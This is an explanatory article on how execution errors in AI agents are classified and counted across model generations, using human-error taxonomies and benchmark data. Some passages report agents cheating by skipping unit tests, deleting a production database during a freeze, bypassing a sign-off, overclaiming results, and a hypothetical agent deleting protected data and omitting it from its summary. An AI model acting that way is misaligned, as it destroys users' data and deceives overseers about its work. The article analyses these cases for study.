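# Have AI agents stopped making clumsy errors? Malformed tool calls, misclicks and lost context across model generations

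## What counts as an execution error in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives a task, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again, until it signals that the task is finished or something stops it. Agents edit programs, search the web, fill in forms and operate desktop software. Ordinary software called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers) provides the model with tools, checks and runs its requests to use them, and returns the results.

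An execution error is a failure to carry out an intended action properly. A model only produces text, which must be converted into actions, and that conversion can fail even when the plan is sound. For example, an agent may correctly identify which line of a program contains a bug, then write its fix in a form that the harness cannot read. Execution errors differ from mistakes of judgement, in which the agent does what it set out to do but the idea was wrong. They also differ from purposeful deviations, in which the agent has an instruction available and departs from it in pursuit of some result. If execution errors become less common as models improve, more of the remaining failures will be of these other two kinds, which need different remedies.

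### One turn of the loop

InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and has a language model generate either tool calls or a reply. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and gives its arguments. So that the model knows what tools exist, the harness sends it a definition of each one along with the user's request and general instructions. Each definition includes a schema, which lists the names and types of the arguments the tool accepts.

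As the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains in *Better Models*, the server joins the instructions, the tool list and the transcript so far into one prompt, with special markers between the parts. The model was trained on many examples of this format, and at some point it writes text that the receiving software interprets as a tool call. The harness parses that text, validates the arguments, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. If validation fails, the model receives an error message and usually tries again.

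Suppose a user wants a program to wait longer before giving up on a connection, and the file `settings.py` contains the line `TIMEOUT = 30`. The agent has an edit tool that takes a path and a list of replacements. (The tool has the same shape as the one in Pi, the coding harness that Ronacher writes about.) A valid call looks like this:

```
{"path": "settings.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "TIMEOUT = 30", "newText": "TIMEOUT = 60"}]}
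```

The harness finds the old text, replaces it and returns a confirmation. Now remove one character:

```
{"path": "settings.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "TIMEOUT = 30", "newText": "TIMEOUT = 60"]}
```

The inner brace never closes, so this is no longer JSON, the notation for structured data that the tool expects. The parser stops and nothing reaches the file. A different fault leaves the JSON intact and adds an argument that the schema does not contain:

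```
{"path": "settings.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "TIMEOUT = 30", "newText": "TIMEOUT = 60",
            "requireUnique": true}]}
```

The extra argument here is a real one. Ronacher found two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, adding `requireUnique` and a whole assortment of other invented names to their edits. In the rejected calls that he inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte. Pi turned them away all the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, silently drops arguments it does not recognise, so the same text can be an error in one harness and pass unnoticed in another. (Some providers can also block such text while the model is writing it, a method called constrained decoding.)

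Last, a call with a wrong value in it:

```
{"path": "test_settings.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "TIMEOUT = 30", "newText": "TIMEOUT = 60"}]}
```

This call parses and matches the schema. If no file has that name, the tool returns an error and the agent can correct itself. If the file exists and happens to contain the same line, the harness has no basis for rejecting the edit. It applies the edit and logs a success, but the program still times out after 30 seconds.

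### Four kinds of execution error

A malformed call is a tool call that cannot be parsed or does not match the schema, regardless of what the agent meant to do. An unclosed brace or an invented argument makes a call malformed, but a wrong path does not.

When an agent makes a syntax error in code, the tool call is valid but the program text inside it is broken. If the agent had supplied `TIMEOUT = (60` as the new text, the harness would have written it to the file without reporting an error, and the fault would have appeared only when Python tried to run the program.

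Agents that operate a screen can misclick. They receive a screenshot and respond with an action, often a click at a pair of coordinates. Even if the call is well formed, the coordinates can be wrong, so the agent clicks "Delete" instead of the "Download" button beside it.

Lost context is the failure to use a fact or instruction that the agent had earlier. A model carries from one step to the next only what the harness puts back into its prompt, and the prompt grows with every exchange. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) it can read and write in a single use, and that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in one turn may exhaust it. The harness then has to drop or condense older material, and can lose a file name or a prohibition in the process. A model may also overlook something that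 is still in the prompt, which looks much the same from outside.

A parser can determine whether a tool call is malformed or code has a syntax error without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Misclicks and lost context are harder to detect. Identifying a misclick requires knowing the target, and attributing a repeated search to lost context requires ruling out that the agent was checking its first result.

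Researchers classify these errors differently. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, puts calls to nonexistent tools and calls with invalid parameters under "decision", and keeps "execution" for timeouts, exhausted turn limits and context overflow. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) does nearly the reverse, putting faulty invocations under "action" and missed context under "reasoning". The percentages that two papers report for "execution errors" may therefore cover almost entirely different failures.

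### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The distinction between a bad plan and a botched performance long predates AI agents. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action other than the one the person intended, and examined roughly 1,000 incidents, such as someone putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. The definition excludes errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, because in those cases the person does what they intended.

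The psychologist James Reason built this into a scheme that safety engineers still use. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, asks first whether the person intended to act, and then whether the actions went as planned. An error is a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the result was still wrong, probably because the plan was at fault. In medicine, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who applies the wrong formula to a dosage has made a mistake. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, classes typing the wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell as a slip, and describes a lapse as an error that happens in the head, usually a failure of memory.

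Under Reason's earlier definition, from 1990, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, a failure of execution is a slip or lapse whether or not the plan behind it was adequate. An agent can therefore make an execution error while carrying out a mistaken plan, such as writing a malformed call to edit a file it should never have been editing. Correcting the format would let the mistaken edit go ahead.

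The last category in the scheme is the violation, which HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, defines as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. HSE adds that violations are rarely malicious and usually come from wanting to get the job done efficiently. In Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), the standard case is Chernobyl, where planners made mistakes and an operator let the reactor's power fall too low (a slip). The staff then deliberately broke one safety procedure after another to complete an electrical test, without intending the explosion that followed.

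In an agent, a misclick is a slip, and so is a malformed tool call that spoils a correct edit. Lost context is a lapse. An agent that rewrites the wrong function because it misread a bug report has made a mistake of judgement. A purposeful deviation corresponds to a violation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an example from an evaluation of an OpenAI agent, which wrote in its reasoning a strategy to cheat by skipping the unit tests, the small automatic checks that its code had to pass.

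Different types of error need different remedies. HSE advises that training will not eliminate slips and lapses, but better design makes them rarer and easier to recover from. It recommends training to reduce mistakes, and workable rules and better detection to deal with violations. For an agent, the equivalents would roughly be a stricter harness for slips and lapses, a more capable model for mistakes, and closer supervision for violations.

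### Where the human categories strain

Norman could ask people what they had meant to do. For his own collection, he used only slips that the person or an observer had recorded immediately, with as full an account as possible of what the person had been thinking. An agent's log contains inputs, outputs and results, so its intention has to be inferred from them. It is also unclear what intention means in a language model. Ezell and colleagues propose similar error categories for agents, from observation through understanding and decision-making to action. They treat these as analytic labels that help in forming hypotheses and don't imply a human-like mental state. "Intended" can sensibly be read the same way here, as whatever can be inferred from the task, the agent's written plan and its neighbouring actions taken together.

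Spreadsheet researchers have long faced a similar problem because they mostly examine finished spreadsheets, which Panko warns show only the outward form of an error. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) notes that the Norman and Reason categories suit studies that observe people at work, and that their reliability on finished products would need to be tested. Many agents provide more evidence than a spreadsheet does because they write out their reasoning before they act. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

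Some errors are also hard to classify even when the evidence is good. Norman counted mode errors, in which someone performs an action that would be right in a different situation, as slips. In one text editor of the period, typing "edit" while the program was waiting for commands destroyed the whole manuscript and left no way to undo the damage. An agent makes a very similar error when it runs a clean-up command on a live database, taking it for the test copy. That is a slip in Norman's scheme but a mistake of judgement under the definitions used here, because the agent carried out the action it intended under a wrong belief.

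### One deleted file

Consider a log entry showing that an agent ran this command and that it completed without error:

```
rm data/orders.csv
```

The command deletes a file. At the start of the session, the user had asked the agent to get a reporting script working and told it to leave the `data` folder alone.

When an agent deletes a file that the user's instruction protected, the log line can be the same for four different kinds of failure. If the agent meant to delete its own scratch copy, `tmp/orders.csv`, but wrote the wrong folder, the deletion is a slip. If the instruction was lost two hundred steps earlier, when the harness condensed the conversation, the deletion is a lapse. If the agent still had the instruction but thought it didn't cover the file, having mistaken the file for a duplicate it had created itself, the deletion is a mistake of judgement. The deletion is a purposeful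 deviation only if the agent had the instruction, understood that it covered the file, and deleted the file anyway because a corrupt row kept crashing the script.

The surrounding record can help distinguish a slip from a deliberate deletion. If the agent next tries to read `data/orders.csv`, a slip becomes more likely. The full prompt at the moment of deletion shows whether the instruction was still there. A final summary that omits the deletion is equally consistent with an agent hiding what it did and one that never registered having deleted anything important. Running the agent again with one circumstance changed, as some experiments on intent do, gives better evidence.

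Real incidents are no easier to classify. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a company founder's production database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, quote the agent's own report that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The report establishes that a freeze was in force and that the agent could describe it afterwards. Because it was written later, it cannot establish whether the agent considered the freeze when it deleted the database, so it doesn't show that the deletion was a violation. The same study describes an Amazon agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access, "bypassed" a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline for about thirteen hours. "Bypassed" suggests purpose, but an agent with inherited access may never have encountered the sign-off. HSE warns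 of similar confusion when investigators judge people, because they often take a mistake that came from poor training for a violation.

The size of the damage doesn't show what kind of error caused it either. Reason writes that terrible outcomes often come from commonplace slips, although managers, journalists and lawyers have a strong tendency to assume a monumental blunder.

Judging the claim that agents have outgrown their clumsiness requires answering two separate questions: whether execution errors have declined from one model generation to the next, and what the remaining failures consist of. Panko reports a 1984 study by Allwood, who watched students solve mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. Six in ten were execution errors, but the students caught 83% of those as they worked, so execution errors made up only 29% of the errors in their final answers. Skipped steps were just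 9% of the original errors, but the students noticed none of them, so they also made up 29% of the errors that remained.

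## How to count execution errors so that model generations can be compared

Allwood found that execution errors were six in ten of the errors made but 29% of those left at the end. Execution errors in AI agents can likewise look common or rare, depending on the denominator.

Studies of agents use three measures. The share of failed runs is the fraction of unsuccessful runs that researchers attribute to an execution error. Errors per task is the number of execution errors in an average run, whether or not the run succeeds. Errors per call is the number of errors divided by the number of tool calls. These invented figures for two models, each attempting the same 100 tasks, show how far the measures can diverge:

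| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 80 | 30 |
| Failed runs caused by an execution error | 20 | 10 |
| Share of failed runs | 25% | 33% |
| Tool calls per task | 10 | 60 |
| Errors per call | 5% | 2% |
| Errors per task | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The newer model fails less than half as often, execution errors cause 10 of its runs to fail instead of 20, and its individual calls are more reliable. Yet someone who saw only the share of failures caused by execution errors would conclude that these errors had become a bigger problem.

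The share of failures caused by execution errors rises because other failures fall faster. If E is the number of failed runs caused by execution errors and J is the number with any other cause, the share is E / (E + J), which rises whenever J shrinks by a larger factor than E. Here J drops from 60 to 20, a third of its old value, while E halves.

Errors per task rises because the newer model makes six times as many calls, which outweighs its lower error rate per call (60 × 0.02 = 1.2 errors per task, against 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the older model). Most of these errors do no lasting harm, because the agent can usually try again. Over the 100 tasks, the older model makes 50 errors and loses 20 runs to them, while the newer one makes 120 and loses 10. Errors per call therefore reflects how well a model avoids errors, and the number of runs lost also reflects how well it recovers.

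The percentage of all attempted tasks that fail because of execution errors is more useful for comparing generations. It is 20% for the older model here and 10% for the newer one. Studies often leave it out, but readers can calculate it by multiplying the share of failures caused by execution errors by the overall failure rate.

### Better models fail on harder tasks

Even when two models attempt the same tasks, they fail on different sets of tasks. Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. An older model fails 40 of the easy tasks and all the hard ones. Execution errors cause 5 of its failures on easy tasks and 20 on hard tasks, where longer runs give it more chances to make a mistake. Execution errors therefore account for 25 of its 90 failures, or 28%.

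Now suppose a newer model solves every easy task but behaves on the hard ones exactly as the older model did. Execution errors then account for 20 of its 50 failures, or 40%. The model is no clumsier than before, but the failures on easy tasks, most of which had other causes, have dropped out of the count.

Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If agents fail hard tasks mostly because they plan badly, then a newer model that passes the easy tasks will have a lower share of execution errors among its remaining failures, and it can look better at execution than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only the tasks that both models failed, or by counting errors in every run, including successful ones.

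Comparisons across several years are harder still, because researchers move to a new benchmark once models solve most of the old one. For example, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page reports that most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, but the best scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, its intended successor. If a 2023 model's failure breakdown comes from an old benchmark and a 2026 model's comes from a new one, any difference between them could reflect the tasks as well as the models.

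### Shares of failed runs in SWE-Bench Pro

That successor came with a failure breakdown that has several of these problems at once. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by Scale AI, which produces AI training data and evaluations. Its public set contains 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The agent receives a codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must submit a patch (a set of code changes) that passes the project's tests. The reference solutions across the benchmark average 107 lines over four files.

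Every model ran in the same harness, SWE-agent. For the failure analysis, each run had a limit of 50 turns and $2. The researchers excluded the runs that resolved their task and gave the last 20 turns of each remaining run to an LLM judge, GPT-5, which wrote a paragraph of reasoning and then assigned the failure to exactly one category. They chose 20 turns because the judge's labels matched human labels better at that length than at 10 or 40.

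Each run gets only one category, so a run with both a misguided plan and a syntax error counts under only one of them. The 20-turn window also hides early errors. If an agent loses track of a requirement on turn 5 and spends the next 40 turns building the wrong thing, the judge sees the later work but not the mistake that caused it.

Deng and colleagues give separate percentages for runs that submitted a patch and runs that did not. Recomputing the shares over all classified failures makes the models easier to compare. The last two columns below show each share multiplied by the model's failure rate, which estimates how many tasks in every 100 the model lost to that kind of error.

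| Model | Tasks resolved | Tool-use share | Syntax share | Tool-use failures per 100 tasks | Syntax failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 28% | 26% | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 18% | 23% | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 70% | 8% | 52 | 6 |

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the other two models from August 2025. Syntax errors cost Opus 4.1 an estimated 18 tasks in 100, down from an estimated 25 for GPT-4o. Opus 4.1's syntax share is only three points lower, which understates the improvement because it also fails less often.

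In the tool-use column, GPT-5 has by far the largest share of errors, even though it resolved the most tasks of the three models. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model best at programming was also the worst at using its tools.

The category shares may be off because the failure totals are too high. GPT-4o resolved about 36 of 731 tasks, so with one run per task and one category per run, it could have at most about 695 failures, but its categories add up to 789. Opus 4.1 has 689 classified failures where about 565 are possible. Some tasks must have been counted more than once, which would distort the shares if the repeats are concentrated in particular categories. In the first version of the paper, Opus 4.1 had 920 classified failures, and GPT-5's tool-use share was 62% instead of 70%. Both versions rank the three models the same way on tool use, so GPT-5's odd result needs another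 explanation.

### How caps can change the meaning of a label

The tool-use category applies only to runs that never submitted a patch. The table has only two other categories for such runs, long context and stuck in a loop. None of the three describes an agent that was working competently when it ran out of turns or money, but the judge still had to choose one.

In the paper's first version, GPT-5 left 457 of its 724 failed runs unsubmitted, and the judge put 446 of them under tool use. The judge also put all 220 of GPT-4o's unsubmitted runs there. For these two models, the "tool-use share" is practically the share of failed runs that ended without a patch. Claude Sonnet 4 also left more than half of its failed runs unsubmitted, but the judge put most of those under long context or loops and only 36 of 404 under tool use.

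GPT-5 may have struggled with SWE-agent's tools, worked slowly and thoroughly enough to hit the caps, or both. Later results suggest that the caps were at least part of the explanation. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting resolves 41.8% of the public tasks, compared with 25.9% under the caps, a difference of about 116 tasks. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the leaderboard's SWE-agent runs had no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. An initial set of GPT-5 runs under those looser limits reached 36.3%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A model that could not operate the tools would be unlikely to gain so much from extra time. But extra turns give an agent time to recover from tool errors, so the gain does not show that there were none.

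The split between submitted and unsubmitted runs also distorts the syntax column. The syntax category applies only to submitted patches, so an agent that rarely submits will have a low syntax error rate. Among submitted patches, again using the first version's counts, syntax errors account for 37% of GPT-4o's failures, 33% of Opus 4.1's and 23% of GPT-5's. This decline is much less steep than the drop from 26% to 8% across all failures.

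A different rule for runs that hit the limit would change the breakdown even if the model stayed the same. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, a model that exceeds its token limit has to submit whatever patch it has, which is then tested. If SWE-Bench Pro had used that rule, many of the runs now counted under tool use would probably have counted as wrong solutions or syntax errors.

### Errors per call in K-Bench

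*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, August 2026) counts errors in every run, not only in failed ones. It gave nine models the same 178 requests, each the first message of a real user's session with a scientific agent sold by K-Dense, the authors' employer. The models ran in an unmodified copy of Pi, the harness from the earlier editing example, with identical tools and one attempt per request. Three LLM judges scored each of the 1,602 runs from 0 to 10.

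The paper reports a tool error rate and a median number of tool calls for each model. Multiplying the two gives a rough number of errors per task. The last column gives the chance that a run contains at least one error, calculated with the formula below the table.

| Model | Mean score | Tool error rate | Median calls | Errors per task | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.04 | 0.04 | 59.5 | 2.4 | 91% |
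| Claude Opus 5 | 7.61 | 0.03 | 47 | 1.4 | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.17 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.96 | 0.09 | 12 | 1.1 | 68% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 4.27 | 0.26 | 11 | 2.9 | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.86 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.1 | 6% |

If each call independently has an error with probability p, a run of n calls has no errors with probability (1 − p)^n and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Opus 5, with p = 0.03 and n = 47, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.97^47, or about 76%.

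The formula implies that as tasks get longer, the chance of an error in a task falls only if the error rate per call falls faster than the number of calls grows. An agent that gets 1% of its calls wrong has a 63% chance of at least one error in a task of 100 calls. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it returns to 63% if the agent takes on tasks of 1,000 calls.

Grok 4.5's error rate per call is three times that of Opus 5, but it makes slightly fewer errors per task because it makes a quarter as many calls. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score and makes more than twice as many errors per task as Grok 4.5. Muse Spark 1.2 makes about as many errors as Sol, but in 11 calls instead of 60, and its score is about half as high. Gemma 4 31B would rank best of the six on errors per task, but its median run is a single call, and it left no output file in 73% of its runs.

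These estimates are approximate because Brueckner and colleagues round the error rate to two decimal places and do not say whether they averaged it over calls or over runs. Opus 5's reported rate of 0.03 could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, which puts its chance of an error between 70% and 81%. The median number of calls also understates the average if a few runs are very long.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one failed call does not make another more likely. But errors tend to cluster, since an agent that misunderstands a tool may repeat the same faulty call. Suppose 100 runs of 50 calls contain 150 errors in total, a rate of 3%. About 78 of the runs will contain at least one error if errors are independent, but at most 15 will if errors come in bursts of ten.

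As a rough check against K-Bench, the formula gives an average chance of 71% across all nine models that a run contains an error, but only 938 of the 1,602 runs (59%) did. Clustering would make the actual rate lower than the predicted one, but so would variation in run length, because very short runs often contain no errors and very long runs count only once however many errors they contain. The formula is therefore better for showing how errors build up over long tasks than for predicting how many runs will contain one.

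Whether a run contains any errors is also a poor guide to whether it succeeds. Runs with no tool errors averaged 5.95 in the judges' scores, while runs with error rates above zero and up to 5% averaged 7.47. Above 15%, the average fell to 4.36. Brueckner and colleagues explain that an error-free run has often attempted nothing demanding. The 5% limit also restricts the middle group to fairly long runs, because a run with even one error needs at least 20 calls to stay within it. Such runs are more typical of the strongest models.

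The nine models in K-Bench all became available between April and August 2026, so the benchmark does not compare model generations. Running the same requests on models from 2024 would provide that comparison.

### When a tool error is not a slip

K-Bench also doesn't define "tool error", which matters because many commands that fail are ones a competent agent should run. A programmer fixing a bug often runs the tests first to see them fail, and an agent may try to open a file just to find out whether it exists. Command-line programs report how they finished through an exit code, where zero usually means success. A failing test suite returns a non-zero code, just as a mistyped command does, and the search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match.

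Harnesses treat these codes differently. *Stop reporting errors for non-zero exits (#262)* changed the Dart programming language's agent tools so that a non-zero exit no longer counts as a tool error. The change was meant to keep models from mistaking failed tests for a failure to run the tool. A count based on the harness's error flags would fall after such a change, even if the same model issued the same commands.

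nilenso's *Pi transcript reference tables* show a narrower way of counting. This analysis of coding sessions in Pi keeps test and build commands in a category of their own, apart from failed calls. By that count, 10 of 1,512 tool steps failed for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (0.7%), and 47 of 3,125 for GPT-5.4 (1.5%).

Claude Opus 5, a newer model, has an error rate of 3% in K-Bench, also in Pi. This does not show that Anthropic's models became four times as clumsy, because the two studies involved different work. In the nilenso sessions, agents worked on software issues, often with a maintainer steering them, while the K-Bench models worked alone on scientific requests. The studies may also count different events as errors. Even the two models in the nilenso data worked on different sets of issues, which could explain the gap between their error rates.

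The error rate also depends on which calls the denominator includes. Most steps in a coding session read or search files, and it is hard to get the format of a simple search wrong. If the denominator includes only calls to Pi's edit tool, the failure rate is 1.6% for the Opus models (4 of 249) and 5.8% for GPT-5.4 (20 of 343). A model that reads more files before each edit will have a lower error rate over all steps even if it is no better at editing.

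### A checklist for reading an error breakdown

- What is the denominator? A share of failed runs can rise while errors fall, so multiply it by the failure rate before comparing models. For errors per call, look for the number of calls per task and for which calls the researchers included.

- Did the models attempt the same tasks? If the breakdown covers only failures, the better model's failures will come from harder tasks. Brueckner and colleagues kept their task set identical by dropping the 22 of 200 sampled sessions that at least one model had not run to completion, mostly because of refusals.

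- Did they use the same harness? CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* page, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT models score higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a bare terminal harness, by margins from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. The harness also decides which events appear in the log as errors.

- What limits did the runs have, and what happened at the limit? A cap in dollars affects models unevenly. The median K-Bench run cost $4.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $4.04 for Claude Opus 5, so a $2 cap like the one in SWE-Bench Pro would have cut off more than half the runs of the two highest-scoring models. Gemma 4 31B averaged two cents.

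- Who assigned the labels, and what were the options? In SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 classified its own failures, and the 87% agreement with human labels that Deng and colleagues cite comes from earlier research. Having several judges helps only if the study states how many must agree. For K-Bench's most common failure label, overclaiming, the figure is 54% of runs if one of the three judges is enough and 13% if all three must agree.

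## Malformed tool calls and broken syntax from 2023 to 2026

Parsers and compilers detect malformed calls and syntax errors automatically, so researchers have counted these errors since the early agent benchmarks. But their counts use different denominators, and most studies compare strong and weak models from the same period instead of successive generations. The best evidence of a decline comes from a few tests that happened to include both an older and a newer model from the same developer.

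### Format errors in 2023

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, ran 27 language models as agents in eight environments. The models ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Llama 2 7B, and the harness recorded how every run ended. "Invalid format" means that the agent did not lay out its reply as instructed. "Invalid action" means that the layout was right but the reply asked for something the environment did not allow. These are percentages of all runs, pooled over the 27 models:

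| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Simulated household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |

In the other two environments, a knowledge graph and a set of riddles, neither error ended any runs, and most runs used up their turns. "Completed" means that a run ended normally, whether or not the answer was right.

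The figures depend heavily on how each environment treated a bad reply. In the database task, the agent had to write "Action: Operation" followed by a SQL database command. The harness checked this format strictly and allowed no retry. In one run, GPT-4 had to change a sports team's capacity in a table. It gave a tutorial-style explanation of UPDATE statements and a template with placeholder names, then said it would now execute the operation. The reply contained neither the required label nor a usable statement. Liu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on formats from their training when the required format is similar but not identical to a familiar one.

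SQL errors in a correctly formatted reply did much less harm, because the database returned an error message. Claude 2 twice left out the quotation marks required around names containing spaces, then got the query right on the third attempt. In the household environment, the harness replaced any reply in an invalid format with the most similar valid action, which probably explains why no household run ended on a format error.

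The same 27 models would have lost fewer database runs if they had been given an error message and a second attempt. Later harnesses usually allow retries, so the 53.3% figure is a poor starting point for a trend line.

AgentBench does show a gap between strong and weak models of its time. Format errors ended 6.0% of runs by commercial models and 10.4% of runs by open ones, and invalid actions ended 4.6% and 13.6%. (The format figures do not fit the table above, where a simple average over the eight environments gives 13.6%, more than either group's share. The two breakdowns must use different weightings or counts.)

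### Errors per call and per problem in 2024 and 2025

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on 150 queries about subjects such as films, patents and the weather, and counted seven types of error in their tool calls. Three of these are clearly malformed calls: a reply in the wrong format, an invented argument name and an argument of the wrong type. For example, one model asked for films with the argument `releasestart` instead of `startyear`, the name in the schema. Another sent the text `"True"` where the tool expected the logical value `True`. The harness reported such errors to the agent, which could then try again.

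The paper reports the share of calls free of each error. Subtracting from 100% gives error rates:

| Model | Wrong format | Invented argument name | Invented tool name | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 5% | 7% | 9% | 67% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0% | 6% | 6% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 6% | 12% | 8% | 70% |
| xLAM-7B | 2% | 14% | 9% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 53% | 40% | 24% |
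| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89% | 63% | 63% | 11% |

The three OpenAI models show no steady improvement. GPT-4 made fewer format errors than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o made about as many as GPT-3.5 and invented argument names more often than either. The comparison may understate GPT-4o's error rate. The paper's formula divides errors by the number of steps a model was allowed, not the number of calls it made, so a model that stops early has fewer chances to make an error. GPT-4o often stopped before making all the calls a query needed.

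Among the small models, training made a large difference. xLAM-7B and Mistral 7B are about the same size, but xLAM's developers had trained it specifically to call tools, and its format error rate was 2%, compared with 77% for Mistral. The DeepSeek model, one of the newest in the table, had the highest format error rate of the three. Its developers had trained it on step-by-step reasoning, which evidently did not teach it to write tool calls.

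Coding agents also have to follow a set format when they edit files. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, has a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in six languages that requires models to write their changes in a specified edit format. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page defines edit-format accuracy as the percentage of problems on which the model complies with that format. A problem on which the model breaks the format lowers this score even if the model goes on to solve it.

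Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent leaderboards, reproduces Aider's figures for several models from the spring of 2025, including two previews of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro released six weeks apart. Both were tested with the same edit format. The March version followed it on 92.4% of problems and the May version on 97.3%, so problems with a faulty edit fell from about 17 to 6. The share of exercises solved rose from 72.9% to 76.9%.

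Models from different developers varied just as much. Claude Opus 4 also reached 97.3%, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reached 93.8% and 90.7%. Aider gives different models different edit formats, so some of this variation may come from the format. The variation also had little to do with how well the models programmed, since o3 solved more exercises than Opus 4 despite making more format errors.

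Faulty edits seem to have lowered o3's score on the leaderboard only slightly. When o3 planned the changes and GPT-4.1 wrote them out, every edit was well formed, and the pair solved 78.2% of the exercises. On its own, o3 broke the format on about 14 exercises but solved only three fewer than the pair. Either o3 recovered from most of its format errors or it would have failed those exercises anyway.

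### When the agent cannot repair its own call

Retries help only if the model can find its mistake. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 trajectories by hand, 300 from each of three models, to see what agents do after an error. The trajectories came from KAMI, a benchmark of office-style tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Each agent had 29 tools and at most 20 turns.

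In one run, Granite 4 Small, a 32-billion-parameter model from IBM, had to create a directory and two empty files. Its first call lacked the final closing brace, and the harness returned an error stating that it had found no valid tool call and requesting better-formatted JSON. Granite tried 19 more times, repeating the call unchanged, altering character escaping that was already correct, and switching to a different tool, where it left out the same brace. In another scenario, six of its 30 runs failed because it could not recover from a rejected call, while two runs recovered from the same kind of error.

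Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a different problem with the harness, which forbade making several tool calls at once, as the model tended to do. Roig had accidentally left this rule out of the instructions, so the model could pick it up only from the error message, which it usually did within a few turns. Many other harnesses would have accepted these calls, and they more often slowed the agent down than made it fail the task. A more serious problem was that Maverick's output sometimes broke down into endless repetition, in some cases starting with an invented tool result. This happened in 14 of its 28 failed runs in one spreadsheet scenario.

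DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three, failed 39 of its 300 runs, and Roig attributes nearly all of those failures to how it interpreted the task or the data. For instance, it guessed which values a column contained or used a table irrelevant to the question. Malformed calls caused a small share of the failures even for Granite. At least seven of its 154 failures came from calls it could not repair, but many more came from trying to add up spreadsheet columns itself instead of running a program.

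Roig also compares V3.1 with its predecessor, DeepSeek V3. The two have the same architecture, but V3.1 was trained further for agent work, and its accuracy on the full benchmark was 92.2%, compared with 59.4% for V3. This is strong evidence that training can make a model a much better agent without making it larger. It is weaker evidence about malformed calls, because every cause of failure affects accuracy and Roig did not analyse V3's trajectories in the same way.

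### Older and newer models on the same tasks

*When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) reports tool errors for two models and their successors. The agents read invoices, looked up the matching records in a database and updated them. Each model attempted the same 1,980 tasks in the same harness. The errors in the paper's tables add up to 23 for GPT-4o and none for its successor, GPT-4.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 44 errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 14. These totals match the models' failure rates, so each total is effectively the number of tasks that failed because of a tool error.

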